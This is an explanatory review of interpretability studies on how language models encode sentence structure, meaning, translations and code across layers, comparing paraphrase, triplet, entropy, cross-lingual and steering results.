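Sorting the existing entries into structure and meaning works poorly, so the two are mostly encoded in the same entries. They can be separated when the map can combine entries into new directions. This result, obtained with different models, data and methods, supports the finding that a linear operation can remove one and largely preserve the other.

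Saha and colleagues found that the separation works at every layer, while the similarity of paraphrases in DeepSeek-V3 depends strongly on depth. These results are compatible because a trained map can pick out a weak signal that has little influence on the distances between whole vectors. But as Saha and colleagues point out, paraphrases in these data often share many tokens, so the signal in the meaning block may partly consist of shared words. The evidence for the structure block is more convincing, because sentences with the same structure shared hardly any tokens.

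### Structure appears earlier in training

The developers of Pythia released copies of the models from many points in training, so researchers can see when each component appears. Acevedo and colleagues repeated their decomposition with Pythia-6.9b and recorded, at each point, the largest share of the squared length that each component explained in any layer. The syntactic centroids explain up to about half very early in training. The semantic share builds up later, mainly in the central layers.

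The structural share had risen greatly by training step 512 of 143,000. Pythia models train on about 2.1 million tokens per step, so they had seen roughly one billion tokens by then, or 0.4% of the total. The structural profile at that step also differs from the final one, and the researchers do not settle why.

Another possible explanation for the late rise of the semantic share is that the semantic centroids are averages of translations, while Pythia's training data are mostly English. Acevedo and colleagues assume that the data include enough text in other languages to produce a signal. But the model may represent the meaning of English sentences well before it can connect them with their translations, and the semantic centroids would not show this. Averages of several English paraphrases would be a better test for this model.

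Tests of what models write also suggest that they learn form before meaning, and these tests don't use translations. Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*, studied rare expressions such as "let alone" and "much less" in Pythia-12b. To test meaning, they checked whether the model was more likely to continue that the tiny rock is easier to lift after "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" than after the same sentence with "or", which implies no such ranking. To test form, they checked whether the model preferred grammatical uses to ungrammatical ones such as "I could lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one". The model learned the form much earlier in training than the meaning. However, the tests of meaning also require knowledge about rocks and lifting, so they may be harder.

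Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, compared how word-form preferences and word vectors develop in Pythia and OLMo 3 models. In the Pythia models, the preference for correct word forms, such as "I love books" over "I love book", began to develop by about 100 million training tokens and levelled off between 1 and 10 billion. The vectors of the tested words moved towards their final directions only later, and settled after more than 100 billion tokens. But a vector that is still moving may already represent a word's meaning, so the time it takes to settle could overstate how long the model takes to learn that meaning.

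Papadimitriou and Prince provide evidence against a strict order. They compared distances between token embeddings in Pythia-12B with human judgments of word similarity, and found that the match was close to its final level within 10,000 steps, or about 7% of training. The match with grammatical classes also peaked early. Information about the meaning of single words therefore emerges fairly early. Combining words into the meaning of a sentence, which paraphrases require, may take longer.

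### Paraphrases and scrambled sentences across models

Scrambling the words of a sentence keeps its vocabulary but destroys its structure and most of its meaning. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* compares scrambled sentences with paraphrases, using pairs of models drawn from a set of 16 that includes BERT, GPT-2, Llama and Mistral models. One model in each pair receives 750 intact sentences, and the other receives the same sentences, paraphrases of them or scrambled versions. Representational similarity analysis then measures how closely the similarities between sentences in one model match those in the other.

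| Input to the other model | Agreement at the second-to-last layer |
|---|---|
| Intact sentences | 0.47 |
| Paraphrases | 0.44 |
| Scrambled sentences | 0.22 |
| Content words only, in random order | 0.21 |

In the first layer, scrambled sentences are more similar to the original than paraphrases are, but paraphrases overtake them within the early layers. One would expect this if early layers mostly represent words and later layers represent what the words mean together.

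These scores measure agreement between models, not how close a sentence and its paraphrase are within one model. Two models can have almost perfect agreement on intact sentences at a layer where each represents paraphrases very differently from their originals. The crossover is still useful evidence that paraphrases don't match only because they share words, since the scrambled sentences share all their words with the originals and match much less well. It is weaker evidence about structure, because scrambling removes both structure and meaning, and some paraphrases may have kept part of the original structure.

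The same work also measures how closely models agree when one of them receives sentences with a changed meaning but mostly the same words. Removing a negation, as in replacing "Nobody is riding the bicycle on one wheel" with "A person is riding the bicycle on one wheel", reduces agreement from 0.43 to 0.18. Exchanging roles, as in replacing "The president advised the doctor" with "The doctor advised the president", hardly reduces it.

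## Why do some tests find a dip in the middle layers?

Swapping the nouns in "The president advised the doctor" reverses who advised whom but keeps the same words. The DeepSeek-V3 experiment did not include sentence pairs like this. Its neighbourhood scores, which compare each sentence with unrelated ones about travellers, letters or rules, are highest in the middle layers.

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tested whether hidden states separate a paraphrase from a near-copy with a different meaning. This separation often dipped in the middle layers and recovered in the later ones. The result is the strongest evidence against the view that models represent meaning best in the middle layers.

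### A sentence, its paraphrase and a near-copy

The test uses triplets of a sentence s, a paraphrase p and a lexical distractor x, which is a near-copy of s. In one triplet, s is "People standing near a table with open pizza boxes", p is "Individuals are positioned close to a table with open pizza boxes", and x is s with "open" changed to "closed".

At each layer, Rizwan and colleagues turn the three sentences into vectors, scale these to length 1 and measure the distances D between them. For vectors of length 1, D = √(2 − 2 cos), so a shorter distance means a higher cosine. A triplet counts as a success if the sentence and its paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor:

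D(s, p) < min[D(s, x), D(p, x)]

The success rate is the share of triplets that pass. If the vectors were random, each of the three distances would be equally likely to be the smallest, so a third of the triplets would pass.

The triplet about pizza boxes would fail before the first layer. Suppose again that embeddings are perpendicular and equally long, with one token per word, and that the sentence vector is the average of all tokens:

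| Pair | Words in common | Cosine | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence and paraphrase | 6 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Sentence and distractor | 8 | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| Paraphrase and distractor | 5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The distractor is about twice as close to the sentence as the paraphrase. To pass, the model has to represent "standing near" and "positioned close to" similarly, and also give the difference between "open" and "closed" more weight than its share as one word in nine.

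Some triplets are even harder. In one, a sentence describes a child who holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake, and its distractor describes a child who looks at a spoon and holds a cupcake. The two contain the same words, so the model has to match each object to its verb.

### Recovery in the later layers

Rizwan and colleagues took triplets from two data sets. CounterFact, a collection of facts for testing methods that edit what a model knows, provided 125,000 triplets. SugarCrepe++ provided 4,752, all made from image captions. Its distractors replace an object, an attribute or a relation, or swap two objects or two attributes.

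They tested Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, each before and after training to follow instructions. They also tested two embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and a KaLM model based on Gemma 3 12B. Developers train embedding models specifically to place texts with similar meanings close together.

When the researchers averaged all the tokens, success rates often dipped briefly in the middle layers, then recovered and levelled off in the upper ones. When they used only the last token, success rates typically stayed flat or rose slowly over the same layers. Only the later layers separated paraphrases from distractors more reliably, and failures on SugarCrepe++ remained common even there.

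The two versions of each general-purpose model had similar success rates up to about mid-depth, after which the instruction-trained version improved faster. The shape of the curve doesn't seem to depend on how the text is presented. When the researchers put different instructions in front of the CounterFact texts, the averaged curves for the instruction-trained Gemma model hardly changed.

The embedding models separated almost all the CounterFact triplets correctly. On SugarCrepe++, they did best when the distractor changed the main object. They did poorly when it changed only an attribute, such as colour or size, or a relation, such as whether a motorcycle is parked inside or outside a building. So even training for similarity of meaning doesn't ensure that the vector moves far enough when a small change in wording greatly changes the meaning.

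Word overlap can be enough to pass a CounterFact triplet, which makes the test less demanding than it may appear. For example, the unfinished statement "Justin Fleming was originally from" is paired with the paraphrase "Justin Fleming was native to" and a distractor saying that Andrew Durante "is originally from" somewhere. The paraphrase shares three of the statement's five words and the distractor shares only two, so averaged embeddings would pass this triplet on word overlap alone. The last token alone would favor the distractor, because the statement and the distractor both end in "from". This may help to explain why last-token vectors did consistently worse than averaged ones on CounterFact, while the two methods were often closer on SugarCrepe++.

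### Where the words are hardest to read

If shared words cause the failures, one might expect the words to be especially easy to read from the hidden states in the layers with the most failures. Rizwan and colleagues checked this with token-identity probes, which try to recover the input token from its hidden state. For each layer, they trained a linear map on text from Wikipedia. The map converts a hidden state h into

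z = Wh + b

The probe then picks the vocabulary token whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to z. W starts as the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged, and training slightly penalises departures from the identity. The probe therefore measures how easily one can get back to the original embedding, not whether any method could recover the token.

Accuracy was high in the earliest layers, fell to its lowest around mid-depth, partly recovered in later layers, and fell again near the output. The layers where tokens were hardest to identify also had the most failures on the triplets.

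This doesn't fit easily with a simple explanation based on words. Rizwan and colleagues suggest that the model is re-encoding its input at this depth, and that shared words can still have an influence even when a linear probe has difficulty identifying those words. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) provides independent evidence that this influence persists. At every layer of nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, two uses of the same word form overlapped more than two different words with the same meaning. In GPT-2, however, the paper's measure of this lexical effect fell with depth, from 0.74 to 0.29, so the effect doesn't explain why triplet failures peak in the middle.

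Sentence structure is another possible cause. "People standing near a table with open pizza boxes" has the same sequence of parts of speech as its distractor, but not as its paraphrase. In the experiments on syntax twins, sentences with the same structure remained similar at every layer even though they shared almost no words. A triplet can therefore fail because the original and the distractor share a structure, and the test can't separate this effect from that of shared words. One could check for an effect of structure by removing the syntactic centroid from all three vectors and repeating the test. In the DeepSeek-V3 study, removing the centroid from the original sentences' vectors made their paraphrases easier to find, with the largest gain in Gemma3-12b.

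Averaging over all tokens may also distort the comparison, because the first token of a text often has an extremely long vector in the middle layers. Suppose the first token's vector is (1000, 0) and every other token's is (0, 1). The vectors of a sentence with nine further tokens add up to (1000, 9), as do those of a distractor of equal length. The vectors of a paraphrase with eleven further tokens add up to (1000, 11). The distractor's total has the same direction as the sentence's, while the paraphrase's differs slightly, only because the paraphrase is longer. Without the first token, all three would have the same direction.

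In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) show that the first token can affect measurements on one of these models, Gemma-3-12b. They measured how similar the layers within each of 16 models are to one another, using averages over all tokens. Only Gemma's layers were less alike than a theoretical reference value, and its first token's vector was about 11 times the usual length at layer 7. Excluding that token, or scaling every token's vector to the same length before averaging, brought Gemma into line with the other models.

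This distortion could deepen the dip in the triplet test, but it can't be the whole explanation, since results for individual tokens also weaken in the middle layers. This happened with the token-identity probes, and also when Rizwan and colleagues trained linear probes on two Gemma models to identify which sense of a word a text uses. The word-sense probes became less accurate at intermediate depths and partly recovered in later layers.

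### Two studies of the same benchmark

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) had judged the middle layers more favourably in *Layer by Layer*. They used the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a collection of tasks that test how useful text vectors are. Typical tasks are sorting customer questions by topic, detecting duplicate questions and predicting people's ratings of how similar two sentences are.

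Researchers tested vectors from every layer of several models on 32 tasks. The models included Pythia and Llama 3, which are decoders, as well as BERT and Mamba, which processes text with a running state instead of attention. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

Rizwan and colleagues also tested each layer on MTEB tasks. In classification, pair classification, retrieval and sentence similarity, performance improved from the early to the middle layers, fell or stopped improving, and then recovered near the top. Reranking scores were almost constant across layers. Clustering scores were noisy but generally rose with depth. The best scores were usually in the last few layers, though not always in the last one.

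The two studies partly agree. If the best layer is the third from the end, an intermediate layer still beats the final one, and Skean and colleagues' main comparison doesn't require the best layer to be in the middle. Rizwan and colleagues also conclude that choosing the final layer by default can be a mistake.

The two studies do disagree on which layer is usually best. The choice of tasks may contribute, since almost a third of Skean and colleagues' tasks were clustering or reranking, where Rizwan and colleagues found no dip. But at least ten tasks appear in both studies, including several of the types that showed a dip. The models also differ. Skean and colleagues did much of their detailed analysis on Pythia-410M, which is far smaller than the 12-billion-parameter Gemma models.

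*Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (Jiang, Yang and Tam, 2026) found that the type of model also matters. The study tracked nearest neighbours from each layer to the next in 31 models on 30 MTEB tasks. In decoders, neighbours changed less in the last third of the layers than in the first third. In encoders, which can use context on both sides of a word, they changed by almost the same amount in both thirds. A curve for BERT, which is an encoder, is therefore a poor guide to the curve for a decoder.

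### Does compression make the middle layers better?

Skean and colleagues explain the strength of the middle layers by compression. In their account, a model filters out unimportant detail halfway through and keeps what matters, which makes the vectors there more useful. They measure compression with prompt entropy, which is low when the hidden states of a text lie mostly along a few directions:

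H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃ + …)

Here p₁ is the share of the hidden states' total squared length that lies along their main direction, p₂ is the share along the next, and so on. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 1.39 for four equal shares and 0.17 for shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01.

In Pythia, entropy falls sharply in the middle layers and then rises again. The dip is deeper in larger Pythia models and develops during training. Skean and colleagues also found that entropy and task performance were strongly associated across the layers of Pythia-410M.

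Image models provide some support for their account. One image model was trained to predict the next patch of a picture, much as a language model predicts the next token. It had both an entropy dip and its best accuracy at intermediate layers. Four image models trained in other ways kept improving up to the last layers.

But compression doesn't seem to be necessary for good intermediate layers. BERT's entropy stays high throughout and Mamba's varies little, yet in both models an intermediate layer outperforms the last one. Compression doesn't seem to be sufficient either. In the models Rizwan and colleagues tested, entropy was lowest around the middle, but performance dipped at roughly 40% to 60% of depth, which covers this low point and the start of the rise after it. KaLM has a similar weak region in the middle even though its entropy stays roughly constant with depth, which is further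 evidence against a direct link between compression and performance.

The drop in entropy may reflect the first token rather than how the model treats most of the text. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, trace the drop to massive activations on that token. In a text of 20 tokens, if the first token's vector is 100 times as long as each of the others, it accounts for 99.8% of the total squared length. Entropy is then close to zero, however varied the other 19 vectors are.

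They confirmed this by intervening in Llama 3 8B. When they removed what the first layer's feed-forward part adds to the first token, entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. The result undermines prompt entropy as evidence that the model condenses a sentence's meaning, although some condensation may also take place. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still associate the compressed phase with good performance on embedding tasks, but they place this phase between about 20% and 85% of depth, which includes both Rizwan and colleagues' dip and much of the recovery after it.

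### Objects, pairs and analogies

Results may differ partly because researchers count different things as meaning. In *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, Bogdan (2025) compared properties of single objects with relations between objects. For the single objects, Bogdan gave Llama-3.2-3b two-word texts such as "An apple". He then trained a classifier on the hidden states at each layer to predict properties people had listed for the objects, such as being edible. The test covered 300 objects and 20 properties.

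These properties were easiest to read in layers 2 to 7 of 28, or at 7% to 25% of depth. Accuracy then declined before rising briefly in the final layers. Relations between two things, such as whether an animal would eat a particular food, were easiest to read in layers 8 to 12. Analogies between two pairs of objects were easiest to read in layers 10 to 15, or at 36% to 54% of depth.

The analogy test is particularly relevant to near-copies because its harder invalid examples keep the same words and change only their roles, like the swap between spoon and cupcake. A valid example is "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken", and the harder invalid version swaps "egg" and "chicken". Bogdan's classifiers could detect the difference around the middle of Llama-3.2-3b, although Llama 3.2 is one of the model families in which Rizwan and colleagues found the middle layers weak. These layers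 can therefore contain information about roles that influences distances too little for a triplet to pass.

The best layer also depends on which token one examines. When Bogdan added about 100 words of filler to the texts and used the hidden state of the last filler word, the original content was easiest to read in deeper layers. Results for the last token of a long text may therefore not be directly comparable with results for the words themselves.

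The 80-layer Llama-3.3-70b had two peaks for relations and analogies, one in layers 12 to 16 and one in layers 25 to 33. The dip between them was clearest in what attention and the feed-forward parts add to the residual stream. It lies between about 20% and 31% of depth, earlier than the dip in the triplet test, so the two dips probably have different causes. Bogdan did not find a double peak in the smaller model.

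### The tests side by side

The studies differ in almost every choice that could affect a depth profile:

| Study | Models | Unit of meaning | Pooling | Comparison | Best layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acevedo and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2-7b | Short statement | Last three tokens, averaged or concatenated | Unrelated statements | Inner layers |
| Acevedo and colleagues | Gemma3-12b | Short statement | Last three tokens, averaged or concatenated | Unrelated statements | Early peak, then a deep dip |
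| Rizwan and colleagues, triplets | Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 | Caption or unfinished statement | All tokens averaged, or last token | Near-copy with another meaning | Later layers |
| Rizwan and colleagues, MTEB | Llama 3.2, Gemma 3, two embedding models | Text of varying length | All tokens averaged; last token for embedding models | Other texts or labels in the task | Usually the last few |
| Skean and colleagues | Pythia, Llama 3, BERT, Mamba and others | Text of varying length | One vector per text | Other texts or labels in the task | Often near the middle |
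| Bogdan | Llama-3.2-3b | Object, pair or analogy | Tokens of one word, averaged | Texts with a different label | 7–25% of depth for objects, 29–43% for pairs, 36–54% for analogies |

### Is a near-copy simply a harder test?

The results may differ because matching neighbourhoods among unrelated sentences is easier than telling a paraphrase from a near-copy. Suppose a paraphrase lies at a distance of 2 from its sentence, a near-copy at 1 and unrelated sentences at about 10. The paraphrase is the closest candidate until the near-copy is added, and then the triplet fails, although no hidden state has changed. The retrieval test on DeepSeek-V3 would still count this as a success, because the correct paraphrase only has to be among the three closest candidates.

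This explains why a model can do very well on one test and badly on another. A rough idea of the topic doesn't help to tell open pizza boxes from closed ones, for example. The explanation also fits the results for embedding models, which coped with a change of person or main object but not with a change of colour or position.

This explanation accounts less well for the shape of the curves. A harder test should lower success at every layer, but that alone wouldn't make success fall in the middle layers and then recover. For that to happen, the differences between near-copies would have to become weaker in the middle layers relative to what the near-copies share, while broad differences in topic stayed strong.

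Evidence on ambiguous words suggests the opposite. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) compares the hidden states of the same word in two contexts that give it different meanings. In three decoder models with 117 million to 32 billion parameters, the distance between the two hidden states grew through the early and middle layers and then partly shrank in the late ones. If distractors behave the same way, they should be easiest to separate from the original sentence in the middle layers.

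The comparison is inexact because the two contexts of an ambiguous word can differ in many words, while a distractor may differ from its sentence in only one. The result of a triplet also depends on the distance to the paraphrase, which the study of ambiguous words did not measure. In that study, the model still distinguished the two contexts after their hidden states converged in the late layers. Its predictions differed most where the hidden states were closest together, and swapping late-layer states between the contexts largely swapped the predictions too. Small distances can therefore reflect important differences in meaning, which a test based on distance alone can miss.

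The difficulty of near-copies also doesn't explain the dip in the MTEB results. Rizwan and colleagues found a dip in classifying customer questions by topic, which doesn't require a model to reject a distractor that differs in one word. In five other models, Cheng and colleagues found that the accuracy of classifiers for sentiment and toxic comments peaked around the middle layers and then stayed fairly level. Both studies used ordinary classification tasks, so the type of comparison can't explain why their results differ.

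### The exception of Gemma3-12b

Gemma3-12b is the clearest counterexample to the proposed reconciliation, because it showed a dip even in an easy comparison. Acevedo and colleagues tested it with the same unrelated sentences as DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2-7b, without any near-copies. The similarity of paraphrases peaked much earlier than in the other two models and then fell to its lowest point in the network.

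The loss of similarity seems to be specific to what paraphrases have in common. A general failure of the neighbourhood measure is unlikely, because the curve for syntax twins in Gemma looks much like those in the other models. The long first token that affects averages over whole texts can't directly explain the loss either, because Acevedo and colleagues used only the last three tokens of each sentence and clipped extreme values.

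The decomposition into centroids supports this, because in Gemma the semantic centroid explains more of a sentence vector in the layers where paraphrases are more similar. Both results come from the same hidden states, so they are not fully independent. But the semantic centroid is an average of translations, so the dip doesn't depend only on how ChatGPT reworded the English sentences.

Gemma 3 12B is also the only model that both teams tested, and both found a dip in it. Three of the six models that Rizwan and colleagues tested are versions or derivatives of it. Some of the apparent conflict between the neighbourhood scores and the triplet test may therefore come from the models rather than the tests. Differences between models can't explain all of the conflict, because Rizwan and colleagues also found the dip on MTEB tasks in Llama 3.2.

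Researchers could separate the two influences by running both tests on the same models with the same pooling. If Qwen2-7b had a dip on the triplets but not in its neighbourhood scores, the type of comparison would be the cause. If it had no dip on either test, the cause would more likely be some difference between Qwen2-7b and the other two models, Gemma and Llama 3.2.

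## Do translations and code show the same rise and fall, and does the model use what they share?

Translation is an extreme form of rewording that replaces nearly every word, and often the word order and script, but keeps roughly the same meaning. If a sentence and its translation also become similar in the middle layers, shared words can't be the main reason. Code allows another test, because a programmer can change how a program is written without changing what it does.

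Researchers have also changed hidden states and checked the effect on the output, because similarity alone doesn't show that the model uses what the states share.

### Novels in seven languages

Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues extended their comparison of English and Italian novels in DeepSeek-V3 to Spanish, German, French, Dutch and Hungarian, using 1,000 to 3,000 pairs of sentences. They averaged the representations of the last 20 tokens and calculated the Information Imbalance, which is low when nearest neighbours in one language are also close in the other.

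For all six languages, English predicted the other language best in the middle layers. For Italian, prediction stays very good up to about 90% of the model's depth, and the curves for Spanish, Dutch, German and French are almost the same. Three Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters have similar curves, but the best layer comes slightly earlier in the larger ones.

The curve for Hungarian has the same shape, but prediction is weaker. The model may have seen too little Hungarian, which has the least text on the internet of the six languages. Or the grammar may be too different from that of English, since Hungarian is the only one of the six outside the Indo-European family. Results from one language aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Testing Chinese would help, since it is unrelated to English but common in DeepSeek-V3's training data. The method may also contribute,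 because if the model splits Hungarian words into more tokens, the last 20 tokens cover less of each sentence.

### The advantage of English

The Information Imbalance depends on direction, so it can show whether English predicts Italian better than Italian predicts English. Suppose the English vectors encode both the topic and the tone of a sentence, while the Italian ones encode only the topic. English would then be the better predictor because its vectors contain more information. Sentences that are close together in English share both topic and tone, so their Italian translations are close too, but sentences that are close in Italian may differ in tone, so their English translations may be far apart.

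In DeepSeek-V3, English and Italian predict each other equally well around the middle layers, where prediction is best. English has a clear advantage in the last quarter of the layers and a small one about 20% of the way through the model. Italian is slightly ahead in the very first layers, possibly because of how the model splits the two languages into tokens. The pattern is similar for the other languages. In Llama 3 8B, English lacks the small early advantage, and its late advantage disappears at the last layer.

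Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues had expected English to do better because it dominates the training data. They take the balance in the middle layers as a sign that these layers store meaning largely independently of language. But the two directions would also balance if each language's vectors contained the same amount of information missing from the other's.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, found a different kind of English bias in the middle layers. Like Lad and colleagues, they applied the model's output matrix to earlier layers, a method called the logit lens. When Llama 3 8B reads Chinese text, neither the next Chinese token nor its English translation is readable in the early layers. After layer 17 of 32, the hidden states are closer to the English translation than to the Chinese token, and this reverses only at layer 31.

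The language closest to a model's middle layers depends on its training data and need not be English. In Baichuan-2, which was trained mainly on Chinese, the middle layers are closer to Chinese tokens even when the input is English. In BLOOM, whose training data are more evenly mixed, they are not clearly closer to any one language. A model can therefore represent two languages similarly, in a format that is still closest to its main training language.

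### Similarity compared with a baseline

Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026), in *LINGUAMAP*, compared exam questions in English with versions in Spanish, French, Japanese, Arabic and Hindi, measuring similarity as the cosine between vectors averaged over all tokens. In BLOOM-7.1B, similarity rises sharply in the early layers, stays between 0.97 and 0.99 in the middle layers, and falls between layers 24 and 30 to 0.36 for Arabic and 0.42 for Hindi. In Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers, similarity from layer 6 to layer 55 is about 0.99 for Spanish and French, 0.95 to 0.97 for Arabic and Japanese, and just under 0.9 for Hindi, and it falls only slightly after that.

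These are raw cosine similarities without a baseline, so the long plateau could be largely due to anisotropy, which is very strong in another Qwen3 model. The differences between languages are more informative, though they may partly reflect script rather than meaning.

Wu and colleagues took 5,260 professionally translated pairs of English and Chinese sentences and, as a baseline, subtracted the average cosine similarity of non-matching pairs at each layer. In Llama 2, Llama 3, Baichuan-2 and BLOOM, matching pairs were clearly more similar than non-matching ones only in the middle layers. This is better evidence than similarity without a baseline that the rise depends on what the sentences mean.

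One can also ask whether the hidden states form groups by meaning or by language. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LASA*, did this with translated requests, such as a request for instructions to build a bomb. They used the silhouette score, which compares a vector's average distance a to the other members of its group with its average distance b to the nearest other group:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

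If the vector for one translation of a request is at an average distance of 2 from the request's other translations and 4 from those of the nearest other request, its score is 0.5. The score is close to 1 when the groups are tight and well separated, and negative when vectors are closer to another group than to their own.

Yang and colleagues calculated the score twice per layer, once with requests grouped by meaning, so that all translations of a request were together, and once with requests grouped by language. The meaning score rises and then falls with depth, and the language score does the opposite. The table shows where the meaning score exceeds the language score by the most.

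| Model | Layers | Layer with the greatest lead | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32 | 14 | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28 | 19 | 67.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 48 | 29 | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 64 | 29 | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 21 | 58.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 25 | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 42 | 65.6% |

The location of the best layer hardly changed when the researchers used a different translation program. But it varies a good deal between models, even within one family, so relative depth predicts it only roughly.

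### Is content stronger than language?

The independent researcher David Noel Ng made the same comparison with pairs of sentences. In *Do LLMs Break the Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis?* (2026), he used eight sentences on topics such as photosynthesis, soup and contract law, each in eight languages. Any two of these can share content, language or neither. The table gives his average cosines for Qwen3.5-27B.

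| | Same content | Different content |
|---|---|---|
| Same language | (identical sentence) | 0.891 |
| Different language | 0.902 | 0.829 |

From about layer 10 to layer 45 of 64, sentences with the same content in different languages are more similar than sentences in the same language with different content. Before and after those layers, language matters more than content. Ng found the same pattern in MiniMax M2.5, GLM-4.7 and GPT-OSS-120B, which come from three other developers.

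The difference between 0.902 and 0.891 is small, and both values look too high. Ng describes them as cosines after subtracting each layer's average vector. That subtraction makes the vectors add up to zero, so the average cosine across all pairs should be slightly below zero, unless a few vectors are much longer than the rest. The averages in the table may therefore have been computed without this subtraction. The layer-by-layer curves are better evidence, but they are based on only 64 sentences.

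The eight topics also have very little in common. A model could give the eight sentences about photosynthesis similar representations just by recognising the topic, without encoding what they say about it. The DeepSeek-V3 experiment on English paraphrases has the same weakness. A stricter version would add sentences such as "Photosynthesis converts chemical energy into light energy" in all eight languages.

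### How translations differ from English paraphrases

Similarity rises and stays high through the middle layers in much the same way for translations and English paraphrases, but it seems to begin falling earlier for translations. In DeepSeek-V3, the similarity of translations begins to fall after about 90% of depth, while that of English paraphrases falls clearly only at the last of 61 layers. The fall for translations begins even earlier in three other models, at about 70% of depth in Qwen3.5-27B, 80% in BLOOM and 86% in Qwen3-32B.

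Translations probably diverge in earlier layers than paraphrases do because the model has to prepare its output in a particular language. Two English paraphrases lead to continuations in the same language and vocabulary, so their hidden states can stay similar through more layers. The comparison is rough, however, because the studies used different measures. Even the two DeepSeek-V3 experiments differ in sentence length and in the number of tokens averaged. Running English paraphrases and translations of the same sentences through one model would allow a direct comparison.

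Image models provide some evidence that the fall depends on what the model learned to do, as Skean and colleagues' tests also suggested. Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues compared 1,000 pairs of different pictures of the same kind of thing, such as two accordions. In ImageGPT, which learns to predict the next piece of a picture, neighbourhood similarity peaked at about 0.35, 42% of the way through the model, and fell to about 0.15 at the last layer. In DINOv2, which learns to describe different versions of a picture in the same way, similarity rose to about 0.65 near the end. However, the two models also differ in other ways.

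### The same code with different spacing

Li, Deng and Nie (2025), in *TOKDRIFT*, rewrote Java and Python programs without changing what the programs do. Eighteen of their rules change only the formatting, by adding a space where the programming language ignores it. Another six go beyond formatting and change the style of names, for example from "sortedLst" to "sorted_lst".

Adding a single space can completely change the tokens in an expression. One model splits ".factorial" into ".factor" and "ial", but splits ". factorial" into "." and " factorial". Li and colleagues compared the hidden states of the last token in each changed sequence, which here are the tokens "ial" and " factorial". There is little reason to expect their embeddings to be similar, even though both tokens end the same expression.

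In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the cosine similarity between the two versions is almost 0 at the input, rises and mostly levels off in the middle layers, and falls again at the last layer. English paraphrases show the same pattern. The fall is surprising here because the next token is often the same in both versions.

Li and colleagues didn't subtract a baseline for unrelated code, so anisotropy may account for part of the rise. It can't easily account for all of it, because two of the spacing rules produce low similarity even in the middle layers. One adds a space between a closing parenthesis and a dot, and the other between an opening and a closing parenthesis. If all hidden states had moved in the same direction, the code with and without these spaces would have become similar too.

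Both kinds of spacing are rare in the code on GitHub, a likely source of training data. For example, Java code with a space between the closing parenthesis and the dot is 0.06% as common as code without it. The training data may have contained too few examples for the model to learn that the space makes no difference.

Similar hidden states in the middle layers also don't guarantee the same result. When a rule changed the input, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's output switched between correct and incorrect about 6% of the time.

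Comparing code with ordinary language is a harder test. Ng wrote each of 12 formulas, such as the one for kinetic energy, as an English sentence, as a Python function with short, mostly single-letter variable names, and in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics. In the early layers, format affects similarity far more than content does. Content matters about as much as format in the middle layers, and slightly more only from about layer 27 to layer 33. Format therefore remains about as important as content even where the three versions are most alike, which was not true of language in the comparison of translations.

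### Activation patching, step by step

All the results so far concern similarity. Activation patching, which Busigin and Pinter used to study how a model joins the pieces of words, can also test whether later layers use what two languages share. For example, a capable model completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". A second prompt, in Italian, is about the number of legs on the animal that lives in an anthill, and the correct answer is 6.

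1. Run the Italian prompt and store the hidden states of every layer.
2. Run the English prompt normally and record the probabilities of "8" and "6".
3. Run the English prompt again, but at one layer and one token, replace the hidden state with a stored one from the Italian run. Let the later layers continue from there.
4. Compare the probabilities with those from the normal run.
5. Repeat this for other layers and tokens.

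If "6" becomes more likely, the copied hidden state contains information about the ant, and later layers can use it even though it came from another language. If nothing changes, the information may be at another token, or later layers may not use it.

The two prompts must have different answers. If the Italian prompt were a translation of the English one, the answer would stay at 8 whether the model used the copied hidden state or ignored it. A hidden state also contains much more than one concept, so copying all of it transfers the language and whatever the model has prepared for the next token. Researchers therefore often change only one direction in the hidden state.

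### Steering one language with words from another

Wu and colleagues tried to change the sentiment of Spanish and Chinese texts with English words. They ran "Good" and "Bad" through Llama 3, took the difference between the hidden states at a middle layer, and added it to the hidden states while the model continued a text. For comparison, they repeated this with the Spanish or Chinese words for good and bad. The table shows how much the average sentiment score changed.

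| Text | Intended change | Words in the text's language | English words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | More negative | −0.018 | −0.004 |
| Spanish | More positive | +0.032 | +0.016 |
| Chinese | More negative | −0.026 | −0.017 |
| Chinese | More positive | −0.025 | +0.001 |

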